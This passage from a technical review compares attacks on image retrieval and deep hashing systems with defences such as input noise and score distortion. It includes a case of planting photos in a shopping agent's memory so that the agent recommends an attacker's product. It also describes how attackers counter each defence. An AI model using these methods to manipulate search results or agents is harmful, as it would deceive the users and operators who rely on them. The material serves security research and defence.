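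BACH's 40,800 queries can't be compared directly with QAIR's 200, because each BACH query returns a hash code and each QAIR query returns a list. *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* assumes that an attacker can't obtain the codes of a system's training images. BACH doesn't need those codes, but it needs the code of every altered image the attacker submits, which a public search page doesn't show.

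Even if the results page printed the Hamming distance beside each result, the attacker would not have enough information to compute BACH's loss, which needs the distances to both the nearest and the farthest items in the sample. The attacker could read the nearest item's distance while that item stayed in the top K, but the farthest item would normally rank far too low to appear.

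## Substitute models in place of queries

BACH uses tens of thousands of queries per image because it gets all its gradient information from the target. An attacker who has a similar model can instead compute exact gradients on that model and send the target only the finished image. Some of these transfer attacks rely on public models and use no queries. Others first query the target to train a copy of it, then use the copy to attack any number of images.

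### Why targeted attacks rarely carried over to hashing

Results from 2021 suggested that transfer was a poor way to steer a hashing system towards chosen results. Xiao and Wang computed targeted attacks on a ResNet-152 and tried them on a ResNet-50. With ordinary classifiers, the ResNet-50 gave about 10% of the altered images the chosen label. With hashing networks, under 1% of the images retrieved the chosen class, although the stronger attacks almost always worked on the ResNet-152 itself.

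A classifier assigns every image one of its labels, so an image pushed out of one class must fall into another, but a hashing system with a retrieval threshold can return nothing. Xiao and Wang set the threshold at 5 bits, so the altered image's code could differ from the target's in at most five positions. About 8.3 million of the 2⁶⁴ possible 64-bit codes are that close to a given code, so a random code has about a one in two trillion chance of being among them. The codes of perturbed images aren't random, but most of the failed ones fell in the empty space between classes and retrieved nothing.

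The way hashing networks are trained also makes perturbations harder to transfer. The networks learn from randomly paired images rather than a fixed set of classes, so the arrangement of classes in the space of codes can vary more between networks. A perturbation that moves an image from lamps to toasters on one network may move it somewhere else on another.

The success rate of under 1% also depends on the strict threshold, and Xiao and Wang expect it to rise with a looser one. A system that always returns the K nearest images, however far away they are, could still retrieve the target when the altered query's hash code differs from the target's by ten bits.

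### Pairs that transfer more easily

Some pairs of starting image and target are much easier to attack than others. Xiao and Wang call a pair vulnerable if the two images are fairly close on the attacker's own model (6 to 18 bits apart in their main tests). After an attack, the mean distance to the target on the unseen model was about 16 bits for vulnerable pairs and 25 for the rest. Both means are far above the threshold of 5, but individual distances vary, and more of the vulnerable pairs end up within it.

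The attacker can find vulnerable pairs without sending a query, because they are defined only by distances on the substitute. This helps an attacker who can choose which pairs to use. For example, a spammer with a hundred adverts who doesn't care which searches they appear in can keep the vulnerable pairs and discard the others. Someone who wants a specific picture to appear in searches for a specific product may not have a vulnerable pair.

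### Perturbations that survive noise

Xiao and Wang also tried to predict, using only the substitute, which perturbations would transfer. They reasoned that each successful image lies in a region where the attack works, and that a large region on one network is more likely to overlap with the corresponding region on another. To estimate the size of a region, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the altered images until too few still retrieved the target.

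Their attack, Noise-induced Adversarial Generation (NAG), builds this test into the search. At each step, it creates up to eight noisy copies of the current image and uses the substitute to measure their average distance from the target. It then moves the image closer to the target, with a penalty if the noisy copies are on average more than 5 bits away. The attacker repeats the search at several noise levels and keeps the image that tolerates the most noise.

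The table gives average success rates over 30 combinations of source and target network. An attack succeeded if the altered image retrieved at least ten images of the target class. The middle row is projected gradient descent with momentum and a random transformation of the image at each step. The transformation stops the perturbation from depending too much on exact pixel positions.

| Attack | Vulnerable pairs | Other pairs |
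|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 11.05% | 0.52% |
| With momentum and random transformations | 11.61% | 0.87% |
| NAG | 16.85% | 1.82% |

Xiao and Wang summarise NAG's gain over projected gradient descent as 1.2 to 3 times. The average gain is 1.5 times for vulnerable pairs and 3.5 times for the others, though the latter starts from a very low base. The gain also varies by model. Attacks computed on ResNet-152 account for half of NAG's success on the other pairs, and when attacks were transferred from DenseNet-161 to ResNet-152, projected gradient descent had a higher success rate than NAG on vulnerable pairs (30.0% against 19.4%).

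Tolerance to noise is an imperfect guide to transfer. With the perturbation budget used in these tests, 70% of the images made with momentum and random transformations survived the strongest noise, compared with 12% for plain gradient descent. Yet the two methods transferred almost equally well on vulnerable pairs. NAG's advantage may therefore come not only from the size of the region but partly from its noisy copies, which keep the perturbation from fitting one network too closely.

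The perturbation budget was 32 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, or about 0.125. That is two and a half times QAIR's limit of 0.05 and four times the 8/255 typical of later hashing papers, so even these modest rates required fairly visible changes.

### Planting an image and waiting

A success rate of 17% is less of a problem for an attacker who plants images in the gallery than for one who needs a single altered query to work. Hamming distance is symmetric, so if the planted image retrieves its target, the target also retrieves the planted image. Xiao and Wang call this query symmetry. An attacker can therefore design the image as a query, add it to the gallery, and wait for someone to search with a picture of the target.

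The attacker can also plant many images at once. If ten vulnerable pairs each had an independent 16.85% chance of working, at least one would work about 84% of the time. In practice the chance would be lower, because images made on the same substitute tend to fail together.

Symmetry holds exactly when the system returns every image within a distance threshold. It can fail when the system returns only the K nearest images, because other gallery images may be closer to the query than the planted one. Suppose a shop has 60 photos of the target product within 3 bits of the customer's picture and shows 50 results. An advert planted 5 bits away will not appear, even if a search with the advert would find the product. Planted images are most likely to appear in searches with few good matches.

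### Copies trained on search results

An attacker without a suitable public model can train a copy on the results the target returns, as Li and colleagues did for QAIR. Three attacks on hashing apply the same idea in different ways.

Li and colleagues' AACH, the attack on image-text search that performed about as well as BACH, builds a substitute for the target model and uses a limited number of queries. It still needs a separate search on the substitute for each new image.

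Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Query-based Black-box Attack against Cross-modal Hashing Retrieval*, removed this search. Their attack, EQB²A, queries the target and uses the neighbours it returns to train copies of the target, called knockoffs. It then uses the knockoffs to train a generator, a network that takes in a clean image and outputs an altered one. Training adjusts the generator's weights according to how far each altered image has moved, as measured on the knockoffs. The trained generator can then alter a new image in one pass, with no further queries.

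EQB²A and AACH both attack image-text hashing. Huang and Shen, in *Efficient Multi-branch Black-box Semantic-aware Targeted Attack Against Deep Hashing Retrieval* (2025), apply the approach to image search with a chosen target class. Their attack, EmbSTar, has three stages:

1. The attacker submits images to the target and receives ranked results. A knockoff learns to reproduce the ranking, while a second loss pushes its outputs towards +1 or −1 so that they behave like hash bits.
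2. A second network combines a picture of the target class with its label and learns to produce a typical hash code for that class.
3. A generator receives the clean image and the information about the target class. It learns to make images whose code on the knockoff matches the target's, while another network, the discriminator, penalises images that look artificial.

The generator thus learns a general way to change an image so that the substitute model assigns it the requested label, and the attacker can reuse the generator for any image.

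Unlike BACH, which uses hash codes, EmbSTar needs only ranked lists, and only to train the knockoff model. These lists are slightly noisy because Hamming distances often tie, which makes the order of neighbouring results arbitrary in those cases. Comparing results from far apart in the list avoids most of these ties, and QAIR's crawl makes this possible with its lists of 1,000 results.

The abstracts don't give query counts. AACH queries "limitedly", EQB²A sends "a few" requests and EmbSTar needs "minimal" queries. The best figure for comparison is QAIR's crawl of 1,111 queries, which reduces the total number of queries only when the attacker targets many images.

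### What EmbSTar and HUANG achieved

Papers on targeted hashing attacks report t-MAP, the mean average precision with the attacker's chosen label treated as correct. A higher score means a stronger attack. The score is above zero even without an attack, because photographs in these datasets have several labels and often match the target by chance.

The next table gives t-MAP for attacks on DPSH, a supervised hashing network, with 32-bit codes. SAAT was the strongest earlier attack in this comparison. HUANG is a later attack by the same two researchers.

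| Dataset | No attack | SAAT | EmbSTar | HUANG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K | 55.9 | 63.1 | 76.7 | 78.2 |
| NUS-WIDE | 46.4 | 51.3 | 60.4 | 63.5 |
| MS-COCO | 35.6 | 45.7 | 53.7 | 55.9 |

EmbSTar adds 14 to 21 points to an unaltered image's score. That is two to three times SAAT's gain, but many results are still unrelated to the target. Huang and Shen give no result for EmbSTar with an ordinary public network in place of the knockoff, so it is unclear how much the knockoff contributes. In QAIR's tests, the crawled copy added only two to six percentage points over a public network.

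Huang and Shen (2025), in *HUANG*, replaced EmbSTar's generator with a diffusion model, a network that makes pictures by removing noise step by step. They explain on their poster that EmbSTar's generation process was unstable and struggled to converge. HUANG adds noise to the clean image, and the diffusion model then removes it. At every step, HUANG also shifts the image towards the target's hash code and pulls it back a little towards the original so that it still looks similar.

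Huang and Shen present HUANG as a black-box attack, but the published method doesn't support that label. Its formulas differentiate the Hamming distance through the hashing model itself, which requires the model's weights, and the paper names no substitute. The stage that learns the target class also reads hash codes from the target. (The formulas contain a sign error as well, since following them would increase the distance from the target's code.)

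HUANG scored 0.4 to 3.6 points higher than EmbSTar in all 36 combinations of hashing method, dataset and code length. If HUANG had the target's gradients, this small gap would suggest that EmbSTar's knockoff is nearly as useful as the real model. If HUANG used the same knockoff without reporting it, the gap measures only the benefit of the diffusion model. The other attacks' scores are identical in both papers, so a shared set-up is plausible but not certain.

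One HUANG test measures a mild form of transfer. On NUS-WIDE, images made for a 16-bit version of DPSH scored 57.7 on the 64-bit version, compared with 68.1 for images made for the 64-bit version and 47.6 for unaltered images. About half the gain remained when the code length changed. SAAT's images scored 42.8 in the same test, which is worse than no attack.

### DiffHash and unseen networks

*DiffHash* reports a harder test, in which the target model has a different backbone (the part of the network that extracts image features) from the substitute. The attack also uses a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, but changes the model's compressed representation of the image rather than the pixels. A language model describes the target image, and a small network called HashAlignNet learns to turn such descriptions into hash codes. The attack then adjusts the compressed image until its hash code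 matches the one for the target image's description, and decodes the result into a picture.

For each dataset, HashAlignNet has to train on 5,000 images with features and hash codes from a real hashing model. Against an unseen target, the attacker would get these features and codes from a substitute model. The black-box test measures how well attack images made with a ResNet-50 hashing network transfer to networks that the attacker did not use. Each table cell gives the t-MAP on one of those networks.

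| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-10 | VGG-11 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| DHTA | 11.1 | 10.6 | 12.2 | 10.7 | 12.1 |
| ProS-GAN | 49.1 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 45.2 | 43.4 |
| PTA | 48.6 | 46.5 | 45.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 |
| HUANG | 34.1 | 42.7 | 51.4 | 49.3 | 50.5 |
| DiffHash | 65.3 | 65.1 | 67.3 | 61.1 | 62.2 |

DHTA, the 2020 attack that steers the hash code by ordinary gradient descent on the pixels, gains only two to five points, which agrees with what Xiao and Wang found a year later. ProS-GAN, which trains a generator, and PTA, which does not, both gain more than 33 points, so low transfer was a weakness of the early attacks, not of hashing attacks in general. DiffHash gains more than 50 points on every network.

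Its authors attribute the advantage to the text descriptions, which carry more meaning than a label. Another likely reason is that an image decoded from Stable Diffusion's compressed representation can't easily contain the fine pixel patterns that fool only one network. It may instead contain visible traces of the target, which any network would detect. The published algorithm has no step that keeps the image within the 8/255 limit set for the other attacks, so some of the advantage could come from larger changes to the image.

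The paper doesn't name the dataset or code length used in this test, and unaltered images score far lower here than in any of its other tests, so the numbers can be compared only within the table. The test also doesn't include a target model trained on different data, which is what someone attacking a commercial service would face.

In the paper's tests with direct access to the hashing model, two of HUANG's scores on NUS-WIDE, 63.49 and 56.11, are identical to the ones Huang and Shen reported for their own models. But unaltered images score 65.34 and 61.98 on DiffHash's versions of those models, compared with 46.39 and 33.85 on Huang and Shen's. The two HUANG scores probably come from the earlier paper, since they would otherwise mean that HUANG is worse than no attack. They are therefore of little use for comparing the two attacks.

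Diffusion attacks use computing time instead of queries. On NUS-WIDE, DiffHash takes about 20 seconds per image and HUANG about 30. ProS-GAN takes 0.06 seconds per image after ten hours of training, so an attacker with more than about 1,850 images would finish sooner with the trained generator.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Transferable Attack against Deep Hashing Retrieval*, also train a generator and improve its transfer by randomly transforming its images and using several source models together. An attacker who only wants to keep images from being found may not need a separate perturbation for each one. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Once and for All*, compute a single perturbation that hides face photographs from hashing-based search and works across people, models and hashing methods.

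### Public encoders make transfer easier

Public encoders such as CLIP give attackers ready-made substitutes. In *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a substitute-based attack on image-text search. The attack uses many random crops and rotations to push an image away from its own captions and towards unrelated ones. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and no queries, it displaced the correct first result on unseen models in 61% to 92% of cases on average.

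The success rate depended heavily on the source model. Attacks made with the version of CLIP that uses a vision transformer succeeded about 91% of the time, while those made with the convolutional version succeeded 61% of the time in caption searches and 68% in image searches. The attack also changes a word in the caption, and changing words alone succeeded in 16% to 39% of cases, so someone who controls only the image should expect a lower success rate.

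### Surrogates against queries in an agent's memory

*Visual Inception* contains the most direct comparison between transfer and queries. Its target is a shopping agent that stores a user's photos and retrieves the five most relevant when the user later asks for advice. The attacker uploads a photo whose embedding is close to a chosen concept, such as a type of furniture the attacker wants to sell. The attack succeeds if the agent recommends the attacker's product and would not have done so without the planted photo.

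The transfer attack computes the perturbation on an ensemble of three public encoders, CLIP, SigLIP and OpenCLIP. The score-based attack estimates gradients from noisy copies of the photo, as NES does in the Order Attack experiments, and receives the exact cosine similarity between the photo and a request. In the decision-based attack, which adapts the Boundary Attack, the attacker sees only whether the agent's memory returned the photo.

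| Attack | Queries | Success rate | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from the ensemble | 0 | 71.3% | 2.1 |
| Score-based | 1,000 | 58.3% | 45.2 |
| Score-based | 5,000 | 64.7% | 218.5 |
| Decision-based | 1,000 | 42.1% | 52.3 |
| Decision-based | 10,000 | 51.8% | 485.7 |

The score-based attacker gets better feedback than a public search page would give, but still does worse with 5,000 queries than the transfer attacker does with none. This is probably because the encoders in the ensemble resemble the target. They all learned to match images with captions, so a direction that moves a photo towards "home office furniture" on one tends to do so on the others.

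It is unclear how closely the substitute models resemble the target in this test. The agent's memory normally uses a version of CLIP that is also in the ensemble. If the test kept that encoder, the attacker had the target's exact weights and was hardly making a transfer attack. However, the ensemble scored 76% to 79% against its own members, while attacks from one encoder on a different one scored 66% to 71%. The zero-query result of 71.3% fits an unseen target better, but the paper doesn't specify the target, and it describes the zero-query test as a separate protocol. The 13-point lead over the 1,000-query attack is therefore not a controlled measurement.

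The comparison also omits the attack most likely to perform best, which combines a substitute model with queries. Both query attacks start from scratch, without the kind of substitute that gave QAIR most of its efficiency. In the shopping agent's case, an attacker could start from the image the ensemble produced and use queries only to improve it. *Visual Inception* does not test this, so its results support choosing good substitutes over blind gradient estimation, but not giving up queries altogether.

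The shop is also a simulation, with scripted users and a far smaller memory than a commercial service would have. A larger memory contains more genuine photos that can crowd out the planted one, and the success rate appeared to fall as the memory grew.

### When queries still pay

Queries are most useful when the target differs from every model the attacker can get. In *Visual Inception*, moving to an unseen encoder of the same general type lowered the success rate by about 12 points, but the gap was 30% for DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. DINOv2 is public, so an attacker who suspects its use can add it to the ensemble. An attacker can't do this with an encoder that a company has trained on its own product photos and customer clicks. In that case, the only good substitute may be a copy trained on the target's search results, which the attacker needs queries to collect.

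Precise goals also favour queries. In the Order Attack experiments, transfer failed even between two networks with the same architecture.

A few queries can also make a transfer attack much more effective by letting the attacker check whether it worked. Suppose an attacker prepares a batch of images offline and tries them one by one. The first success would take about six tries on average at NAG's success rate for vulnerable pairs, and about 55 at its rate for other pairs. If the images tend to fail together because they share the same substitute, using several substitutes should help. The attacker needs only a yes or no for each image, and far fewer queries than it takes to estimate a gradient.

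If an adversarial image narrowly fails, more queries can correct it, as in QAIR, but only while the substitute model still provides useful directions for changing the image. If the attack stalls, as QAIR did on its failed images, retraining the substitute on the query results already collected, or switching to another substitute, would probably help more than sending more queries.

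## Random noise in the input or the features

Every query attack compares the system's answers to nearly identical images. If the operator adds a little random noise to each query, two answers may differ because of the noise rather than the attacker's change. An ordinary user, who sends one image and wants roughly the right results, should barely notice. The main defences of this kind, and two related ones that distort the returned scores, come from research on classifiers, so their effect on a system that returns a list of images is partly estimated by calculation.

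### Why noise hurts an attacker more than a user

Random noise moves a score only slightly because it is almost perpendicular to any given gradient. Suppose the operator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, about five steps on the 0 to 255 scale, to each of the 150,528 pixel values in a 224 by 224 image. Changing every value by 0.02 in the most damaging direction could move the score up to 388 (the square root of 150,528) times as far. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) found in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that random noise of this size lowered a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 73.0%.

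The attacker is looking for much smaller differences. Let ν be the standard deviation of the operator's noise and μ the size of the attacker's trial step (σ in the earlier formulas). Each query gets fresh noise, so random gradient-free estimation becomes

g = [L(x + μu + νv₁) − L(x + νv₂)] / μ · u,

where v₁ and v₂ are the two noise patterns. For small changes the loss is nearly linear, and the bracket splits into

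μ(∇L · u) + ν(∇L · (v₁ − v₂)).

The first term is the signal the attacker wants to measure, and its typical size is μ‖∇L‖. The second is the error, and its typical size is √2·ν‖∇L‖, where the factor of √2 comes from two independent noise patterns. The error is therefore typically √2·ν/μ times as large as the signal, however steep the loss is.

The ratio ν/μ also determines how often the attacker mistakes a harmful random direction for a helpful one, or the reverse. For a linear loss, this happens with probability arctan(√2·ν/μ)/π. To estimate the gradient as accurately as without noise, the attacker needs 1 + 2(ν/μ)² times as many directions.

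| ν/μ | Directions misjudged | Directions needed, compared with no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9% | 1.08 times |
| 1 | 30% | 3 times |
| 2 | 39% | 9 times |
| 10 | 48% | 201 times |
| 20 | 49% | 801 times |

Qin and colleagues prove a similar result without assuming a linear loss. Their upper bound on the number of queries is proportional to (ν/μ + 0.71)², so when ν/μ is large, the bound also rises with the square of the noise.

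### Longer steps or repeated queries

The attacker can reduce the error without extra queries by taking longer trial steps, since doubling μ halves ν/μ. This works until the step is so long that the loss no longer changes linearly along it. On ImageNet, lengthening the step from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the success rate of NES from about 95% to 77%. But when the noise and the step were both 0.01, NES hardly ever failed on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues argue that earlier work, including *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021), overestimated the protection from small noise because it did not consider longer steps.

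The attacker can also send each image M times and average the answers, a method called expectation over transformation. This divides the error by √M, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many queries. A trial step ten times as long would also reduce the error to a tenth, without extra queries, as long as the loss stays close to linear.

An attack that estimates gradients learns more from measuring a new direction than from measuring an old one again. For a fixed number of queries, the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is proportional to 1/(M + 2(ν/μ)²), which is highest when M is 1. Repeats are more useful in a random search, which keeps or rejects each trial immediately and can't correct a wrong decision by averaging over other directions.

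The experiments by Qin and colleagues fit this account. They gave attackers 10,000 queries per image and set ν to 0.02. The Square attack is a random search that changes square patches of the image. On ImageNet, ten repeats raised its success rate from 65% to 83%, while the success rate of NES fell from 24% to 22%. NES used a trial step of only 0.001, a twentieth of the noise, so a longer step would have helped it far more than repeats.

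Averaging recovers the gradient of a smoothed loss rather than the original loss. Qin and colleagues treat this limit as a lasting benefit of the defence. However, the operator also adds noise to the finished adversarial image, so the attacker needs to lower the smoothed loss anyway.

### The effect on a 35-query attack

QAIR needed an average of 35 queries on the shopping datasets, and its successful attacks took about ten rounds of two queries. In each round, the target's output determines whether the image moves forwards or backwards along the substitute model's direction. If a share p of these decisions is wrong, and every round matters equally, progress slows to 1 − 2p of its normal rate. An attack that normally takes ten rounds would then need 25 rounds (50 queries) with 30% of decisions wrong, and 100 rounds (the full limit of 200 queries) with 45% wrong.

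The attacker could recover some accuracy by repeating each query and averaging the results. Sending every image four times would halve the noise but raise the average number of queries from 35 to 140. Reducing the noise to a fifth would take 25 repeats, or 875 queries, and reducing it to a tenth would take 100 repeats, or 3,500 queries. At 500 queries a day, 3,500 queries would take a week for one image instead of a few minutes.

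It is less clear that QAIR would need these repeats. Li and colleagues multiply the substitute's direction by 0.1 to make the trial image, but don't say how they scale the direction. If its typical entry is 1, noise of 0.02 is a fifth of the trial step, and would reverse 9% of the decisions for an attacker using random directions. The substitute's direction is also better than a random one. If its cosine with the true gradient is 0.02, the signal is about eight times as strong as with a random direction, and on a smooth loss the noise would almost never reverse the decision.

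A ranked list changes in jumps, however. Noise can make two similar products swap places, and QAIR's relevance-based loss reacts strongly to such swaps, which makes it more informative but also more sensitive to noise. Noise would also make QAIR lengthen its trial step less often, because it does so only when two successive losses are identical. The attacker would also have to check an apparently successful image several times, since the original results might have disappeared by chance.

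If noise makes the target's answers useless, the attacker can still rely on the substitute model alone. On the bird dataset, a transfer attack with momentum lowered recall almost as much as QAIR did, so even this much noise would prevent little of the drop in recall.

### Random Noise Defense

Qin and colleagues' Random Noise Defense adds Gaussian noise to the image once per query and runs the network as usual. It needs no retraining and hardly any extra computation. A second version first fine-tunes the network on noisy images so it tolerates more noise.

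The table gives success rates for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. Qin and colleagues adjusted each attack's step size and tried up to ten repeats, so the results apply to attackers who know about the noise. Bandit reuses earlier gradient estimates, and SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient.

| Defence | Accuracy | NES | Bandit | SignHunter | Square |
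|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 100% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| Noise, ν = 0.02 | 73.0% | 76% | 46% | 69% | 90% |
| Noise, ν = 0.05, with fine-tuning | 71.2% | 58% | 40% | 65% | 85% |
| Noise, ν = 0.05, on an adversarially trained network | 58.2% | 14% | 19% | 37% | 61% |

The noise works best against attacks that rely on many small measurements. It has little effect on Square, which still succeeded on 90% of the images, averaging about 82 queries per successful attack. Square changes a whole patch at a time, so each change it tries is large compared with the noise. QAIR also succeeds in tens of queries by taking a few large steps, so it would probably respond to the noise more like Square than like NES.

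The defense in the last row protects much better, but most of the loss in accuracy comes from adversarial training (training on attacked images), which lowered accuracy to 61.6% even without noise.

Qin and colleagues left out attacks that use a substitute model, reasoning that attackers rarely have the target's training data. QAIR builds a substitute model without those data, so the defence's main experiments omit a realistic kind of attack, which is also the kind that has worked best on retrieval.

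### Noise inside the network

*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) adds the noise to the output of one or more hidden layers instead of the pixels. Its formula for misjudged directions resembles the one above, with an extra factor for how sensitive the loss is to the hidden features relative to the pixels. When this factor is large, a small amount of noise in the features hides a large change in the image. The factor also tended to rise as an image got closer to being misclassified, so the defence should become stronger during an attack.

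Disturbing the attacker more is no advantage if it harms ordinary users equally, so Nguyen and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise at the same loss of accuracy. They found that noise in deeper layers of VGG19 could disturb the attacker more for each point of accuracy lost. This is probably because the images most affected by the noise had large margins, so their labels seldom changed.

The next table shows approximate success rates for Square on ImageNet after 10,000 queries, calculated from the accuracy before and after the attack. Each defence was set to lower accuracy by about two points, though on VGG19 the drop was closer to three. Without a defence, Square succeeded on practically every image.

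| Network | Noise in the input | Noise in the features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49% | 47% |
| VGG19 | 75% | 69% |
| DeiT | 17% | 13% |
| ViT | 21% | 19% |

Adding the noise to the features instead of the input helps a little, but the choice of network matters far more. The noise protected the vision transformers, DeiT and ViT, much better than it protected the convolutional networks. The most accurate retrieval systems now use vision transformers, but Nguyen and colleagues don't test whether this result holds for transformers that produce embeddings.

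These figures also depend heavily on the evaluation. With input noise on ResNet-50, Square's success rate was 49% in this table, which uses the standard attack, but 90% in tests by Qin and colleagues, who adapted the attack to the noise. The noise lowered accuracy by about two points in both evaluations. The higher success rate is a better estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. With noise in the features of a ResNet-50, accuracy under Square was 54.5% after 1,000 queries without repeats. When the attacker sent every image ten times and used 10,000 queries, accuracy fell to 21.1%. In a separate run with similar noise, accuracy was 52.8% after 10,000 queries without repeats. Extra queries therefore helped Square little unless the attacker used them to average the responses to repeated images.

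Noise can badly disrupt decision-based attacks, because they search for the decision boundary by repeatedly halving an interval. One wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half, and all later queries in that search are wasted. Under SignFlip, a decision-based attack, a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 20.5% to 85.5% with noise in the input and to 82.5% with noise in the features. This protection lowered accuracy on unattacked images by more than four points. RayS, another decision-based attack, remained more effective than the score-based attacks even with these defences.

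Such results are partly due to attacks that assume the system always gives the same answer to the same query. *Closing the Gap* (2023) found only one decision-based attack that allows for a random classifier, PSJA, and notes that noise easily defeats the others. HopSkipJump, OptAttack and Sign-OPT, which Li and colleagues ran on retrieval, all use binary search and would probably do badly against a noisy system unless the attacker repeated queries.

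### Distorting the scores

Random Logit Scaling leaves the image and the network alone and changes only the reported confidence. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all the logits by a random positive number m, drawn afresh for each query. This raises the ratio of any two probabilities to the power m:

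p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)^m.

If only two classes matter and their probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, the system returns 0.55 and 0.45 when m = 0.5, and about 0.98 and 0.02 when m = 10. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same, but the attacker can't tell whether a rise in confidence came from the image or from m.

Dashtbani and colleagues compared this defence with the earlier ones on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with the same perturbation budget (0.05) and query limit (10,000). The table shows the attacks' success rates.

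| Defence | Accuracy lost, in points | NES | Bandit | Square | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise in the input, ν = 0.02 | 2.1 | 84% | 53% | 75% | 52% |
| Noise in the features | 0.2 | 80% | 68% | 78% | 58% |
| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 57% | 28% | 49% | 21% |

The results in the last row are strong because the attacker learns little more than the label. When m is drawn evenly from 0.5 to 1,000, it exceeds 10 about 99% of the time, so the system usually reports near-certainty. A service that doesn't need to publish confidence scores could get much the same protection by leaving them out. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't stop decision-based attacks, which use only the label.

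Averaging weakens this defence too. In their CIFAR-10 tests with the same range of m, Square succeeded on 43% of images without repeats and on 76% with 25 repeats. The successful attacks with 25 repeats took 889 queries on average.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense that uses no randomness, so an attacker gains nothing from averaging identical queries. For each query, the defense computes the true gradient of the attacker's loss, then adjusts the reported probabilities so that a gradient estimated from them points as far from the true one as possible. It keeps the top label the same and changes the probabilities by at most 0.5 in total. The extra calculation adds about 15% to the time per query.

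With a limit of 1,000 queries, the defence lowered Square's success rate from 99% to 31% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and from 98% to 34% on an ImageNet vision transformer. AAA, an older deterministic method that also reshapes the scores, did better on the transformer, at 27%. But attackers can exploit its fixed pattern. Dashtbani and colleagues built an attack that reverses direction whenever it stops making progress, which raised Square's success rate against AAA from 46% to 81% on CIFAR-10.

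Javeri and colleagues tested Gradient Confusion against that attack and against averaging, which succeeded 30% and 24% of the time on the vision transformer. They conclude that the defence withstands adaptive attackers. However, plain Square reached 34% on that network, so neither adaptation improved on an attack not adapted to the defence. A stronger test would start from plain Square and try to correct the misleading direction, perhaps with gradients from a substitute model. A small correction might be enough. Over 100 steps of Square on ten CIFAR-10 images, the misleading direction was on average only 25 to 28 degrees from the true one, so following it would still lower the true loss.

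### What would carry over to retrieval

An operator can add noise to a query image for retrieval just as for classification, without changing the stored gallery embeddings. Retrieval is harder, though, because the noise has to preserve a whole page of results rather than only the top label.

This could be a serious problem, because random perturbations of up to 8/255 usually removed most of the top five products in Zhou and colleagues' tests on JD SnapShop. If the perturbations were uniform over that range, their standard deviation was about 0.018, close to the 0.02 that lowered the ImageNet classifiers' accuracy by only two points. The perturbations may have been coarse colour patterns, which change results more than independent pixel noise does. Even so, an operator with a very large gallery would probably have to use weaker noise than these classifiers did, or fine-tune the network on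 noisy images first.

Noise added to the query's embedding is easier to control. Suppose images A and B are at squared distances of 0.50 and 0.52 from the query and are 0.6 apart from each other. If the operator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in the embedding, the gap between the two squared distances has a standard deviation of 2 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.012. The gap without noise is 0.02, so the two images swap order in about 5% of searches. An unrelated image at a squared distance of 0.90 has practically no chance of ranking above A.

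The noise would reorder nearly tied results, but clearly better matches would stay ahead of clearly worse ones. Shoppers would hardly care which of two similar lamps came first. The noise would disrupt the Order Attack most, because that attack depends on the order of similar products and its perturbation budget on JD SnapShop was only 1/255. An attack like QAIR, which pushes the query out of its neighbourhood altogether, has a larger effect to measure.

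In a hashing system, the operator could add noise to the network's outputs before the sign function. Outputs close to +1 or −1 would keep their signs, while those near zero would sometimes flip. This would interfere with BACH, which compares codes after very small changes to the image. Querying each image four times to offset the noise would increase BACH's 40,800 queries to 163,200.

But noise could also give an attacker information that the undefended system hides. Without noise, outputs of −0.05 and −0.04 always produce the same bit, so the attacker can't tell them apart. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, the bit flips in 16% of queries at −0.05 and in 21% at −0.04. The flip rate gives the attacker a graded signal, much like the smoothed success rate that decision-based attacks can create with their own noise. Telling these two rates apart reliably would take more than 400 repeats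 of each image, so the leak helps only an attacker who can make many queries.

Operators may also dislike giving different answers to the same search. They could generate the noise from the image file, so that identical files get identical results. This would stop an attacker from submitting the same file repeatedly and averaging the results, but the attacker could still get new noise by changing a single pixel by one step.

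Random Logit Scaling has no effect when a retrieval system returns only a ranked list, because multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged. It could help on a service that also shows similarity scores, as JD's API did, because an attacker could no longer compare a score with the one from the previous query. But the ratio of two distances in the same list would stay the same, and an attacker trying to make two products swap places could use it. Scaling an embedding would be even less useful, since cosine similarity does not depend on a vector's length.

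Gradient Confusion has the same problem. It distorts probabilities while keeping the top label unchanged, but a list of images without scores has no probabilities to distort. A version for retrieval would have to return different images or reorder them, and ordinary users would see those changes too.

### Tests on defended retrieval models

There appears to be no published test of these four defences against a query attack on retrieval or deep hashing. The closest experiment is in the QAIR supplement, where Li and colleagues attacked two kinds of defended model on the CUB-200 bird dataset. One used robust training, an early form of adversarial training, and the other used an input transformation, which altered each image before the network processed it.

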